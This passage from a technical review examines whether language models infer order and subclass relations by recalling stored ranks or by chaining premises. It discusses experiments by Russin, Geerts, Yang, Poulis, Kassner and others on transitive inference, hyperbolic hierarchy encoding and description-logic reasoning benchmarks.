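A learner with both strategies should show the first pattern on familiar items and the second on new ones. It could also show the first pattern on new items if it built ranks from their premises before answering. Russin and colleagues expect this to be rare because the learner would have to read every premise to answer a single question.

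### The same reversal in people and models

In their first experiment, 40 people learned the order in which imaginary aliens preferred seven pictures. Each of the 100 training questions compared two neighbors in the order and came with feedback. The participants then answered questions about all pairs of these pictures with the clues hidden, and about new pictures with the clues shown in scrambled order.

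Accuracy rose with distance for the memorized pictures and fell for the new ones. Response times fit the theory even better. For new pictures, they rose from about 5 seconds for neighbors to 15 seconds for the most distant pair, but for memorized pictures they stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds. Only 22 of the 40 people individually showed both accuracy trends, possibly because each answered just 40 questions of each kind. But 39 of the 40 took longer on distant pairs when the pictures were new.

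Russin and colleagues also trained ten small transformers from scratch and found the same reversal. Those networks learned from worked examples of stepping through premises, so the result shows that one network can learn both strategies, but not that it would do so without such examples.

The language models are a better test because nobody trained them for this experiment. Russin and colleagues tested 22 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For familiar items, they asked for comparisons, such as which of two countries has the larger population, without giving premises. For new items, they gave ten statements, in scrambled order, that together ranked eleven people by height. They excluded four models that did no better than chance on the familiar items. In 15 of the remaining 18, accuracy rose with distance on the familiar items and fell with distance on the new ones.

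The models gave these answers immediately. Russin and colleagues then let them write up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning and measured how many tokens each model needed to reach 90% of its best accuracy. In 18 of the 19 models with enough data, new items required more tokens than familiar ones, and the number of tokens grew with distance.

Longer text could simply contain more padding, so they also counted the inferences that two models wrote out. A question at distance d requires d − 1 inferences. On new items, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct each wrote at least 90% of the required inferences within 512 tokens at every distance. This is good evidence that the models were applying transitivity repeatedly, using the result of one inference in the next.

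The reason immediate answers get worse with distance is less clear, since the network processes every premise before it answers. Russin and colleagues suggest that the fixed number of layers may limit how many steps fit in one pass, or that models rarely learn a method for longer chains during training. Limited depth alone probably doesn't explain the decline in larger models, because Merrill and Sabharwal's doubling construction needs only 26 layers for eleven items and Qwen3-32B has 64. However, the construction also needs blank tokens for workspace.

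The reversal may also depend on how researchers pose the problem. Russin and colleagues note that two earlier studies put the premises in the prompt and found that language models' accuracy rose with distance. Russin and colleagues left out questions about items near the ends of each line, because some models answered those more accurately, and used the prompt format that gave the highest accuracy among 54 candidates.

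### When the premises contradict what a model knows

When the premises put familiar items in a false order, they conflict with the stored ranks. Russin and colleagues tested whether this conflict produces content effects by having 99 people read eight statements ordering nine animals by weight and answer questions according to those statements. The statements were true for 49 people, whose median response time was 1.9 seconds. The other 50 read statements that put the animals in a scrambled order, and their median was 10.3 seconds. For animals two or more places apart, people in the scrambled group were right 83–87% of the time when the correct answer was also true in reality, and 56–61% of the time when the correct answer was false in reality.

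The language models had explicit instructions to use only the comparisons in the prompt. Each of the 22 models answered questions on five subjects, such as the populations of US states, giving 110 combinations of model and subject. In 81 of them, immediate answers were more accurate when the premises followed the real order than when they reversed it. In 98 of the 110, accuracy on the reversed order rose as the models wrote more reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues found similar results with syllogisms.

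Writing out the steps did not always stop a model from using stored knowledge. In one problem, the premises reversed the real order of eleven US states by population, and the question was whether New York was larger than Alabama. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct correctly built one chain from New Jersey down to Texas and another from Kansas down to New Jersey. It then joined them with "Texas > Kansas", which is true in reality but appeared nowhere in the prompt. It noted that this created a loop, but still relied on the added step to answer "true".

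### Disabling one strategy at a time

If the strategies are separate, it should be possible to damage one without damaging the other. Russin and colleagues found a direction in Qwen3-32B's internal vectors along which states are ordered by population, and erased each state's position along it. The model got worse at comparing populations from memory, but its accuracy did not drop when it wrote out its reasoning first.

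Disabling 32 of the model's 4,096 attention units, those that attended most to the relevant premises while it reasoned, lowered accuracy after reasoning but hardly changed comparisons from memory. Erasing a random direction or disabling random units had little effect. The results were similar for the populations of countries and cities, and for the small transformers, where disabling two units per network was enough.

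These interventions are strong evidence that the two abilities depend on different parts of the network, but weaker evidence of how each part works. Flipping the rank direction reversed the small transformers' answers. In Qwen3-32B, it only pushed accuracy toward chance, so the model's knowledge of populations probably has a more complicated structure than a single line. Disabling the units that read the premises would hurt any method that uses the premises, whether or not it applies a rule. The inferences the models wrote out are better evidence that they apply one.

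### How training shapes the strategy

Whether a network memorizes answers or works them out from premises depends on its training data. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 orderings of the same items and varied how common each ordering was. When a few orderings dominated, the networks memorized them and did poorly with new ones. When all were equally common, the networks learned to use the premises but did poorly when they had to answer from memory. Over a wide range in between, they learned to do both. Ordinary text probably falls in that range, since it repeats stable facts such as the sizes of countries but also describes many people and objects that appear only once.

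A network can also learn to use premises without learning transitivity. In *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models*, Geerts, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers on orderings of seven images, asking only about neighboring pairs during training. When the ordering stayed the same throughout, the network stored it in its weights and also answered correctly about non-neighboring pairs, doing better on more distant ones. When each problem had a new ordering with the premises in the context, the network learned to find the matching premise and copy its label. It then failed on non-neighboring pairs unless they included an item from one end of the ordering.

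Nothing in the training indicated that the relation was transitive, so that failure is not a logical error. Copying would be the right policy for a non-transitive relation like "is next to". Once Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs in the training, the network did make transitive inferences from the context.

They also found an exception to the division between ranks for stored knowledge and steps for new premises. Some networks that were first trained to fit linear equations to examples in the context could then make transitive inferences about new orderings. Their accuracy rose with distance, as if they were assigning ranks on the spot. Networks trained on distant pairs showed no distance effect. The direction of the effect is therefore a clue to a network's strategy, but it doesn't show whether the knowledge came from the weights or the prompt. A flat result leaves the strategy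 unknown.

Prompts can make a similar difference in large models. Geerts and colleagues told seven language models to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle, and allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The number line worked better in every model except the smallest, and the gap was widest when the premises contradicted real-world knowledge. Because the models could not write out steps, the instructions must have changed how they processed the premises internally.

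### From a line to a hierarchy

These experiments on distance all use relations like "taller than", which rank every item in a single order. Subclass relations don't, because a class hierarchy can branch. For example, Sparrow and Trout are both subclasses of Animal, but neither is a subclass of the other.

Ranks can't represent even a hierarchy as small as sparrows, birds and trout. Suppose A ⊑ B holds for different classes A and B exactly when r(A) < r(B). Since every sparrow is a bird, r(Sparrow) < r(Bird). Trout are not birds, so r(Trout) must be at least r(Bird). But then r(Sparrow) < r(Trout), which would make every sparrow a trout. A model that compares ranks could therefore do very well on heights and populations and still be unable to answer questions about classes.

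The stepping strategy also needs changes to work on hierarchies. On a line, a walk that reaches one end without finding the other item shows that the item lies in the other direction. In a hierarchy, climbing from Sparrow to the top without meeting Trout doesn't show that Trout is below Sparrow. If classes can have several superclasses, a model using this strategy also has to choose between paths. In Russin and colleagues' problems, one of any two people is always taller, so their models never had to recognize that neither of two items is above the other. The classes in the PrOntoQA problem about Alex also form a single line, apart from the yumpuses.

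Lin and Ng's results for real hierarchies show no clear trend in accuracy with distance. Their probe accepted 65.8% of true pairs that were one link apart, 65.6% of those four links apart and 58.3% of those six links apart, but there were only 40 pairs at six links.

### A geometry for trees

A geometric strategy can still work for classes if the space has more structure than a line. *Language Models as Hierarchy Encoders* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) retrained small language models to place class names in hyperbolic space, a curved space where distances grow very quickly toward the edge. Broad classes go near the center and narrow ones farther out.

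Hyperbolic space suits trees because a parent can have many children that are all close to it but far from one another. On a flat plane, at most five children can be closer to their parent than to one another, because the lines from the parent to any two of them must be more than 60 degrees apart. A hyperbolic plane has no such limit. Flat spaces with hundreds of dimensions can also fit many more than five, so hyperbolic space is an efficient choice for a language model but perhaps not the only one.

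He and colleagues train with two objectives. One pulls each class toward its parent and away from classes that don't contain it, and the other keeps parents closer to the center than their children. They then score a possible subclass relation by

s(A ⊑ B) = −[d(A, B) + λ(‖B‖ − ‖A‖)]

Here d(A, B) is the hyperbolic distance between the two classes, ‖A‖ is A's distance from the center, and λ is a tuned weight. The distance term separates related classes from unrelated ones, and the second term gives the relation a direction. In one trained model, Berry and Fruit are 6.7 apart and lie 16.6 and 15.3 from the center, respectively. With λ set to 1 for illustration, "every berry is a fruit" scores −5.4, "every fruit is a berry" scores −8.0, and "every computer is a fruit" scores −20.3. The distance term rules out the computer, and a line of ranks has no equivalent term.

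The main test was to train a model on the direct subclass links in WordNet and then have it predict the indirect ones. Each true link came with ten false ones, either random or taken mostly from siblings. The scores below are F-scores, which combine the share of accepted links that are true with the share of true links that the model accepts. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.09.

| Model | Random false links | False links between siblings |
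| --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM, a small language model, before retraining | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| MiniLM with ordinary fine-tuning | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| MiniLM with hyperbolic retraining | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Hyperbolic vectors without a language model | 0.86 | 0.83 |

The retrained model recovers indirect links well, although it never chains two statements. The last row suggests that most of this ability comes from the geometry, since vectors that contain no information about language do nearly as well. The language model helps more with unfamiliar hierarchies. After training on WordNet alone, its score on a database of diseases rose from 0.39 to 0.70 when the false links were random, and from 0.24 to 0.57 when they were sibling links.

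He and colleagues take the low scores before retraining as a sign that ordinary language models know little about hierarchies. But they tested this knowledge crudely, by measuring how similar the vector for a sentence such as "A berry is a fruit" was to the vector for the same sentence with the last word masked.

In such a space, distance no longer separates the strategies as cleanly. Suppose an ancestor B lies on the path from A to the center. Then d(A, B) = ‖A‖ − ‖B‖, and the score becomes (λ − 1)(‖A‖ − ‖B‖), which rises with distance if λ is greater than 1 and falls if λ is less than 1. So remote ancestors could be either easier or harder than near ones for a model that stores a hierarchy geometrically. Anyone who repeats Russin and colleagues' experiment with familiar classes would need to know more about the geometry to interpret the result. The number of reasoning tokens should distinguish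 the strategies better, because looking up a stored position takes no more tokens for a remote ancestor than for a near one.

### Branches, with and without written steps

Tong and colleagues compare written proofs with direct answers on problems closer to a class hierarchy. They measure a set of problems by its depth (the number of steps a solution takes) and its breadth (the number of different problems in the set). Their main experiment uses 23 million statements in propositional logic. Written proofs helped on broad, shallow sets, especially in larger models. On a deep, narrow set about fitting pigeons into holes, direct answers were up to 50 percentage points more accurate. A common failure on this set was that the model kept writing its proof and never reached an answer.

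Another experiment tested whether this happens outside propositional logic, using very small transformers and separate chains of symbols, like several family lines with no connection between them. The networks were trained on pairs of symbols up to a certain distance apart, then tested on pairs farther apart. One version answered immediately, while the other first listed all the symbols in the second symbol's chain.

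Doubling the number of chains cut the immediate version's accuracy on the longer distances to roughly a quarter, while the version that wrote a list stayed accurate. Longer chains hurt the listing version more. Doubling the width of the network doubled the chain length that the immediate version could learn, but raised it by only about 40% for the listing version, because one relevant symbol is harder to pick out of a long list.

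Class hierarchies tend to be broad and shallow. WordNet has about 74,000 noun classes, but "computer" is only nine links from the top. If the results for these small networks carry over to language models, written steps should help with subclass questions. Tong and colleagues do not assume this. Their language models also learned from fixed proofs, whereas current reasoning models develop their own way of writing through reinforcement learning.

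Their chain experiment also doesn't test the direction of the relation. In every false pair, the two symbols came from different chains, so a network only had to recognize whether both came from the same chain. A network that accepted "every animal is a sparrow" as readily as "every sparrow is an animal" would have lost no points. A fuller test would put a branching hierarchy of invented classes in the prompt and ask about reversed pairs and siblings as well as true ancestors at different distances.

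## Tests of reasoning in description logics

A class hierarchy contains only one kind of statement, that one class is a subclass of another. Real ontologies also define classes by how their members relate to other things, and reasoning with these definitions takes more than following subclass links. A medical ontology, for example, can define a disease by the organ it affects.

### Constructors, axioms and facts

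Description logics build new classes out of existing ones with operators known as constructors. An interpretation still gives every class name a set of objects, and it also gives every relation, such as "teaches", a set of pairs of objects. The constructors then have these meanings:

| Constructor | Members |
| --- | --- |
| C ⊓ D | Everything in both C and D |
| C ⊔ D | Everything in C, in D or in both |
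| ¬C | Everything that is not in C |
| ∃r.C | Everything that has relation r to at least one member of C |
| ∀r.C | Everything that has relation r only to members of C |
| ≥n r.C | Everything that has relation r to at least n members of C |
| ≤n r.C | Everything that has relation r to at most n members of C |

Poulis, Tsalapati and Koubarakis (2024), in *Transformer-based Language Models for Reasoning in the Description Logic ALCQ*, combine several of these to say that every postdoc has a PhD, teaches at most two postgraduate courses and is not an academic:

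Postdoc ⊑ ∃has.PhD ⊓ ≤2 teaches.PostgraduateCourse ⊓ ¬Academic

The constructors don't always match everyday English. For example, someone who likes nobody belongs to the class of people who like only quiet people, because they like nobody who isn't quiet.

An ontology can contain class axioms, such as "every postdoc has a PhD", and facts about individuals, such as "Anna is a postdoc" and "Anna teaches Logic 2". Description logics treat missing information as unknown. If Logic 2 is the only course listed for Anna, she may still teach others that the ontology leaves out. The answer to a question can therefore be "true", "false" or "unknown".

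Researchers have tested language models on three of these logics:

- **DL-Lite** can state that one class is a subclass of another, that two classes share no members, and that everyone who teaches anything is a teacher. It can also reverse a relation, turning "teaches" into "is taught by". Its simplicity lets programs answer questions about large collections of facts quickly.
- **EL** has ⊓ and ∃r.C, but no "not", "or", "only" or counting. It is common in medicine and biology.
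- **ALCQ** has all the constructors in the table. It includes ALC, so its worst cases are far harder than those of EL.

### An inference that leaves the chain

Take three axioms in EL:

- Every case of appendicitis is an inflammation of some appendix.
- Every appendix is an intestinal organ.
- Every inflammation of an intestinal organ is an intestinal disease.

It follows that every case of appendicitis is an intestinal disease. If r stands for "is an inflammation of", the axioms have the form

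A ⊑ ∃r.B, B ⊑ B₁, ∃r.B₁ ⊑ A₁

and the conclusion is A ⊑ A₁. To see why it follows, take any case of appendicitis. The first axiom says that it inflames some appendix. By the second, that appendix is an intestinal organ, so the case is an inflammation of an intestinal organ. The third axiom then makes it an intestinal disease.

In an ordinary chain, such as the one from wugs to blicks, every step is about the same object. Here the second step is about the appendix, not the appendicitis. The reasoner must track two objects and the relation between them, draw a conclusion about the second object, and then return to the first. A model that treated "is an inflammation of" like "is a" would conclude that appendicitis is an intestinal organ.

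The relation also has to match. If the third axiom were about infections of intestinal organs, nothing would follow about appendicitis, just as nothing follows from combining "slower than" with "furrier than".

Yang, Chen and Sattler (2026), in *Large Language Model for OWL Proofs*, identify conclusions of this kind using two numbers, the size of the justification and the atomic distance. (OWL is the standard web language for ontologies.) A justification is a set of axioms that entails the conclusion but would not if any axiom were removed. The atomic distance is the number of direct links in the shortest chain of named classes from one class in the conclusion to the other. In a plain chain of five axioms, both numbers are 5. In the appendicitis example, the justification has three axioms but the distance is only 1, because no named class lies between appendicitis and intestinal disease.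 When the justification is larger than the distance, reaching the conclusion usually takes more than chaining.

### Doubts in 2023

The position paper *Large Language Models and Knowledge Graphs* (Pan, Razniewski and colleagues, 2023) noted doubts about whether language models could infer subclass relations at all, or learn entailments that hold in only one direction. It also noted that their training text may overlap with the databases researchers use to test them, which makes it hard to tell memory from reasoning.

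*Language Model Analysis for Ontology Subsumption Inference* presents OntoLAMA, a set of tests in which a model must decide whether one class expression from an existing ontology, such as one about food, entails or contradicts another. The model receives no axioms to reason from, so the tests mainly measure its prior knowledge of the subject.

### Training on 384,000 examples

Poulis and colleagues avoided the problem in *Transformers in the Service of Description Logic-based Contexts* (2023, revised 2024) by supplying the axioms and making them nonsensical. Their software generates small random ontologies in ALCQ, and HermiT, a conventional reasoning program, works out what follows from them. Templates then turn the logic into English sentences such as "All people that admire someone furry are smart." The dataset has 384,000 examples, balanced between true, false and unknown. A question's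 depth is the number of statements needed to justify its answer.

They trained DeBERTaV3-large, a relative of BERT, to choose among the three answers. It reached 99.7% on new examples from the same generator. They also trained versions on shallower questions only and tested them on deeper ones:

| Deepest questions in training | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Depth 4 | Depth 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
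| 1 | 73.1% | 71.3% | 77.6% | 76.5% |
| 2 | 99.5% | 99.5% | 84.5% | 83.5% |
| 3 | 100% | 100% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |

The third row suggests a learned rule, since accuracy barely drops beyond the depths in the training data. The first row is harder to interpret because the chance level could be higher than the 33% expected from guessing among three answers. The answer to every question in this table is true or false, so a model that could recognize unknown questions by some other means would get half of the questions in this table right by guessing.

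The software that generated the dataset made questions whose answer was "unknown" by picking terms at random, so they often had nothing to do with the ontology in the prompt. Poulis and colleagues also tested their model on ProofWriter, an older dataset in which even the unknown questions use terms from the prompt. It scored 95.2% on true questions and 94.0% on false ones, but only 50.8% on unknown ones. They suspect the model had learned to answer "unknown" when a question looked irrelevant.

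The model did better on other transfer tests. It scored 99.6% when "only" and "or" became more frequent, and 94.0% on 1,500 questions about faults in fuel cells. When arbitrary codes replaced the names of people, classes and relations, it still averaged 95.3%. But when the questions also used logicians' phrases, such as "is subsumed by" instead of "if … then", the average fell to 58.5%.

So the model could handle new fillers but not new words for the logical operations. Jiang and colleagues found something similar when they replaced "all" with "a subset of". Here, a small model was trained on only one way of expressing each operation, so nothing in its training taught it that "is subsumed by" means the same as the wording it was trained on.

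The model answered 24 of 29 handmade questions correctly but failed on a more basic inference. Told that Anne is red and green, it correctly answered that she is red and that she is green, but when asked whether she is red or green, it answered "unknown". Its 99.7% score on random ontologies had not revealed that it lacked the rule for "or", one of the simplest in the logic.

The researchers also tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the simpler half of the dataset, with 100 questions at each depth. After nine worked examples, GPT-4 scored between 77% and 89% on questions with a true or false answer, with no clear decline beyond depth 2. GPT-3.5 fell from 84% on facts stated in the prompt to 57% at depth 5.

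These models could write only three tokens per answer, which left no room for a chain of thought. GPT-4's average of 20% without examples, on the test version with codes and logicians' phrases, is also misleading because the model was evidently answering "unknown" to almost everything. It got full marks on questions whose answer was "unknown", but the paper's 2023 version reports scores of 0% to 4% at each depth from 1 to 5. Nine examples raised the average to 65%.

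### Negative statements and large sets of facts

Wang, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Understand DL-Lite Ontologies?*, tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and LLaMA3-8B on the simplest of the three logics. They first tested whether the models could recognize correct syntax, using 150 well-formed axioms and 150 that contained an error such as a misplaced ⊓. GPT-4o's F-scores ranged from 88% to 100%, depending on the ontology and the instructions. Without instructions, LLaMA3-8B scored 67% on two of the five ontologies, the same score a model would get by accepting every axiom.

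Given the class axioms of a real ontology, GPT-4o deduced all of the conclusions in the test, and the other two models deduced most of them. However, the score measured only the share of true conclusions that a model deduced, with no penalty for accepting false ones.

To test individual rules, Wang and colleagues built five small ontologies with labels like C₁ and R₁ in place of words. The models did well on the three that required positive chains or reasoning about individuals. They did poorly on the two where most conclusions were negative, and their explanations were often wrong. Giving the models examples and written rules helped little.

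A typical negative inference goes from "every dog is a mammal" and "no bird is a mammal" to "no dog is a bird". It takes one more step than a chain of positive statements, because the reasoner must first turn "no bird is a mammal" into "no mammal is a bird". A model that had learned only the common pattern of chaining positive statements would fail on such inferences.

The evidence is thin, however. In one of the two negative ontologies, six of the 16 conclusions concern relations that cannot hold between any objects. For instance, R ⊑ ¬R means that any two things related by R are not related by R, which can be true only if R never holds. People too might reject such statements as contradictions. The models also failed on the other ontology, which has no such statements, but it has only eight conclusions.

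GPT-4o did better with reversed relations. If the prompt said that "employs" is the inverse of "works at" and that someone works at a hospital, the model could usually deduce that the hospital employs that person. Its results on detecting contradictions were mixed. When asked whether an ontology was consistent, it had an F-score of 94.5% on a set about economics, but only 69.0% on a more complex set, where giving the same answer every time would have scored 66.7%.

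The worst failures occurred with large sets of facts, though not all of them involved reasoning. In one test, all three models scored zero on the two largest ontologies because the input exceeded their size limits. In another, the researchers split an ontology into ten parts, gave them to GPT-4o in turn and asked 14 queries. It answered none of them completely correctly and sometimes named the wrong students. Each query required the model to find every matching individual across all ten parts, so failing to recall one would make the answer incomplete even if every inference was sound.

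### Writing proofs from real ontologies

Yang and colleagues asked for more than a yes-or-no answer. They took 490 conclusions from three real ontologies: 350 from SNOMED CT, a clinical terminology with over 350,000 axioms, 70 from GO-Plus, which covers genes, and 70 from FoodOn, which covers food. The atomic distances ranged from 4 to 16. Each prompt gave the conclusion and a shuffled list of axioms, half of them relevant. The irrelevant axioms were on similar subjects but were not part of any justification of the conclusion.

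The worked example in their prompt illustrates the task. The goal is to prove D ⊑ E from these axioms, where ≡ means that each side is a subclass of the other:

1. A ≡ ∃r.B
2. C ⊑ B ⊓ H ⊓ I
3. D ≡ ∃r.C ⊓ G
4. E ≡ A ⊓ F
5. D ⊑ F ⊓ J
6. D ⊑ K

The model first has to extract the axioms it needs, which are all but the last. It then simplifies each one, so that the second becomes C ⊑ B and the first becomes ∃r.B ⊑ A. Finally it derives the conclusion:

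- Since D ⊑ ∃r.C and C ⊑ B, D ⊑ ∃r.B.
- Since ∃r.B ⊑ A, D ⊑ A.
- Since D ⊑ F as well, D ⊑ A ⊓ F, and therefore D ⊑ E.

The first two lines have the same form as the appendicitis example.

The reasoning program ELK checked every step. A derivation counted as correct only if each step followed from the given axioms or from earlier valid steps, and the last step reached the goal. The extraction score was the number of axioms in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number in either. A model that listed every axiom in the prompt would score 50%.

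These are the results on SNOMED CT for six of the eight models when the prompt included five inference rules and a worked example. The last column counts badly formatted answers as failures.

| Model | Correct format | Extraction | Correct derivations, formatted answers | Correct derivations, all cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 83.4% | 99.2% | 93.5% | 78% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.7% | 95.9% | 72.1% | 53% |
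| Magistral-Small | 33.7% | 84.8% | 32.7% | 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.6% | 86.9% | 51.6% | 9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 97.4% | 42.2% | 7.7% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 99.7% | 39.8% | 6.6% | 7% |

The bottom two models nearly always produced the right headings, but they chose premises less well than a model that listed them all. Yang and colleagues conclude that the two models had mostly learned the structure of the answer. This is surface form in a literal sense. Yet when these models simplified an axiom, the result followed from the original more than 93% of the time. Like the models Saparov and He tested in 2022, they could take valid steps but were bad at choosing which ones to take.

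At the other end of the table, o4-mini, a low-cost reasoning model from OpenAI, wrote complete proofs of seven or eight steps that an independent program accepted. It did about as well without the five rules, deriving the conclusion in 79% of all cases. It must therefore have already learned rules of this kind or inferred them from the example.

### The 5,000-token limit

Each model could write at most 5,000 tokens per answer, and for a reasoning model this normally includes the reasoning. A model that reasons at length may reach this limit before it gives an answer in the required format. The table fits this explanation, because Qwen2.5-32B, which doesn't reason at length first, almost never got the format wrong, while Qwen3-8B usually did.

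So neither of the last two columns measures ability fairly. The cases a model finishes are probably easier, so 93.5% is likely too high for o4-mini. Counting every unfinished case as a failure gives 78%, which may be too low. If every badly formatted answer would have been correct with more room, o4-mini would score about 95% on all cases. The same calculation gives a range of 53% to 79% for Qwen3-32B.

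The limit also makes it harder to tell how much the inference rules improved reasoning. Qwen3-32B solved 18% of all SNOMED CT cases without the rules and 53% with them, mostly because more of its answers were correctly formatted. The share of correctly formatted answers rose from 29.7% to 73.7%, while accuracy within those answers rose from 62.0% to 72.1%.

When the axioms were in English, doubling the limit to 10,000 tokens raised o4-mini's share of correctly formatted answers only from 84.0% to 85.4%, which suggests that the limit was not its main problem. This comparison didn't include the other models or the harder conclusions, where a higher limit might matter more.

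### Chains, relations and irrelevant axioms

Both o4-mini and Qwen3-32B did consistently well when the justification was about the same size as the atomic distance, however large the two quantities were. They did much worse when the justification was larger than the distance. This comparison separates the kind of reasoning from the amount, because the models handled long chains better than relational proofs even though a long chain can involve as many axioms.

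To study this further, Yang and colleagues collected 261 more conclusions from SNOMED CT in which the justification had at least three more axioms than the distance. They gave them to o4-mini without rules or examples:

| Measure | Original conclusions | Hard conclusions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct format | 92.0% | 51.7% |
| Extraction | 99.5% | 94.4% |
| Correct single steps | 92.3% | 79.7% |
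| Correct derivations, formatted answers | 80.3% | 32.4% |
| Correct derivations, all cases | 74% | 17% |

The token limit may account for much of the drop in correct format, but it doesn't easily explain why complete, well-formatted proofs were so much more often wrong. The model still found nearly all the right premises, and about four in five of its steps were valid. It probably couldn't have gotten so many steps right if it had no rule for relations. More likely, it applied the rules unreliably, and few proofs were correct because a single invalid step makes the whole proof wrong.

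Irrelevant axioms had a large effect too. In this experiment o4-mini again had no rules or examples:

| Irrelevant axioms for each relevant one | Correct format | Extraction | Correct derivations, formatted answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 92.0% | 99.5% | 80.3% |
| 5 | 80.6% | 95.5% | 73.1% |
| 10 | 78.3% | 87.7% | 64.3% |
| 20 | 61.7% | 79.0% | 56.0% |

Description logics are monotonic, so the correct conclusion was the same in every row. The decline could be due to misleading shared words or to the longer search, since a proof with ten relevant axioms would come with 200 irrelevant ones. The fall in the extraction score suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding the premises. The standard prompt also included a statement that only half the axioms were necessary, which would have been misleading if it was kept at the higher ratios.

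Testing the model with equal numbers of irrelevant axioms on similar and on unrelated subjects would help distinguish the two explanations. If only the axioms on similar subjects caused errors, the model would be relying on their wording.

Changing the notation mattered much less. When English sentences replaced the formal axioms, o4-mini's extraction score fell from 99.5% to 96.0%. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that the complexity of the logic matters more than how it is written. But the comparison covers only the choice of premises, because ELK can't check a proof in English. The differences might be larger for derivations.

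Like the earlier studies, this one tested models that others have since surpassed. It found the weakness on relational proofs in o4-mini and Qwen3-32B with a short output limit. This does not show that the stronger models of late 2026 share it.

### Questions without the axioms

Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *OntoURL*, present their benchmark as a contribution to the debate over whether language models can manipulate structured symbolic knowledge. They tested 20 open models on 58,981 questions drawn from 40 ontologies. The models did well at recognizing stated facts about classes, worse at the tasks labeled as reasoning, and worst at building parts of an ontology.

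However, the reasoning questions generally don't include the ontology. In one, the model must choose the inferred superclass of "malt friability" in an ontology of crops, and the correct option is "barley trait". Anyone who knows that malt usually comes from barley can answer this without inferring anything from axioms. Qwen2.5-72B scored 92.1% on such questions, almost the same as its 92.6% on relations that the ontology states directly. There may be little difference between the two kinds of question for a model that isn't given the ontology.

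The description logic task gives the model a class expression and asks whether anything could belong to that class. One expression describes something that has both zero and three framework agreements of a certain kind, which is impossible. The best score without examples in the prompt was 68.9%, compared with about 50% for guessing. Zhang and colleagues conclude that current models have difficulty with precise symbolic reasoning.

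That conclusion is too strong for this task. The models had to answer only "true" or "false", so they couldn't write out their reasoning. Some expressions may also be impossible only because of axioms in the ontology that the model didn't see. A larger model can't do much about missing information, which may explain why Qwen2.5 scored only slightly higher with 72 billion parameters (68.4%) than with 3 billion (67.9%).

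### Familiar content

Real ontologies raise the same problem as syllogisms about roses and flowers. A model has probably read that appendicitis is an intestinal disease, so it may know the conclusion of a proof before it reads the axioms. Familiar names can also help it choose premises, since a proof about appendicitis is likely to use an axiom about the appendix.

Step-by-step checking removes some of this advantage. In Yang and colleagues' test, a model that filled a gap with a true medical fact from memory would lose the point, because that fact was not among the axioms. The 93.5% score is therefore much better evidence of rule-following than a high score on OntoURL, where a model can answer correctly just by remembering the fact.

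They also removed between one and four necessary axioms from proofs in SNOMED CT and asked o4-mini whether the remaining axioms were enough to prove the conclusion. The conclusions were still part of the medical ontology, so a model that judged by familiarity would tend to accept them. Yet o4-mini's F-scores were all around 0.93, while calling every set of axioms complete would have scored 0.67. There may be a shortcut, because removing an axiom can leave a class that appears only once in the list. But the model was at least responding to the premises and not just to the plausibility of the conclusion.

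The model did become worse at recognizing which of the remaining axioms were relevant as more went missing, with a decline of up to 38%. This is possibly because it normally recognizes relevance by completing the proof, which it can't do when a necessary axiom is missing.

A direct test would replace every name in the 261 hard conclusions with an invented word, and ELK could still check the proofs. A second version could change a single relation, so that one axiom is about inflammations and the next about infections. Nearly all the words would stay the same, but the conclusion would no longer follow. A model that tracks which relation connects which objects should reject the conclusion, while one that links axioms by shared class names would probably write the same proof.

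## Networks trained on controlled facts and rules

Nobody outside the companies that build large models can say for certain which facts were in the training text. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020) ran into this problem in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?* when they tested two pretrained models, BERT and its relative RoBERTa, on capital cities. The models had to complete sentences of the form "X is the capital of Y" and "Y's capital is X". The better model gave matching answers in 59 of 60 cases, as if it had learned that one relation is the inverse of the other. But a Google search returned 54,800 pages containing "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 containing "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta", so the model could have seen both sentences in training.

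When experimenters train a network from scratch on invented facts, they know every sentence it has seen, so a correct answer about a held-out fact can't be recall. The answer must come from some regularity in the training data, though not necessarily from the rule the experimenters had in mind.

### Six rules in an artificial world

Kassner and colleagues trained BERT from scratch on triples such as (leopard, faster than, sheep), with arbitrary codes replacing the words. The vocabulary had 5,000 entities, 500 relations and 1,000 attributes. They built a separate set of facts for each of six rules. In each set, half the relations followed the rule and the other half appeared only in random facts. The network was trained on all the premises and 90% of the conclusions. It then had to fill in the last element of each remaining conclusion, with no premises in the prompt.

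| Rule | Example | Precision on held-out facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly ⇔ a bird is able to fly | 98.3% |
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle ⇔ Michelle married Barack | 98.4% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer ⇔ soccer thrills John | 87.2% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal ⇒ a dog has hair | 80.5% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big ⇔ Jupiter is not small | 20.5% |
| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep, and sheep than snails ⇒ leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

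Precision on the training facts was above 99.9% for every rule, so the network had memorized what it read. For four of the rules, it could apparently also generalize beyond those facts. It failed completely on composition, the rule closest to subclass reasoning. Composition combines two relations into a third, and transitivity is the special case in which all three relations are the same.

### What the network learned about order

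The score for symmetry is misleading because the network treated every relation as symmetric, as though "the dog chased the cat" implied that the cat chased the dog. Kassner and colleagues tested relations in reverse that had appeared only in random facts, which gave no reason to think them symmetric. After training on (e, r, f), the network completed (f, r, ?) with e in nearly every case.

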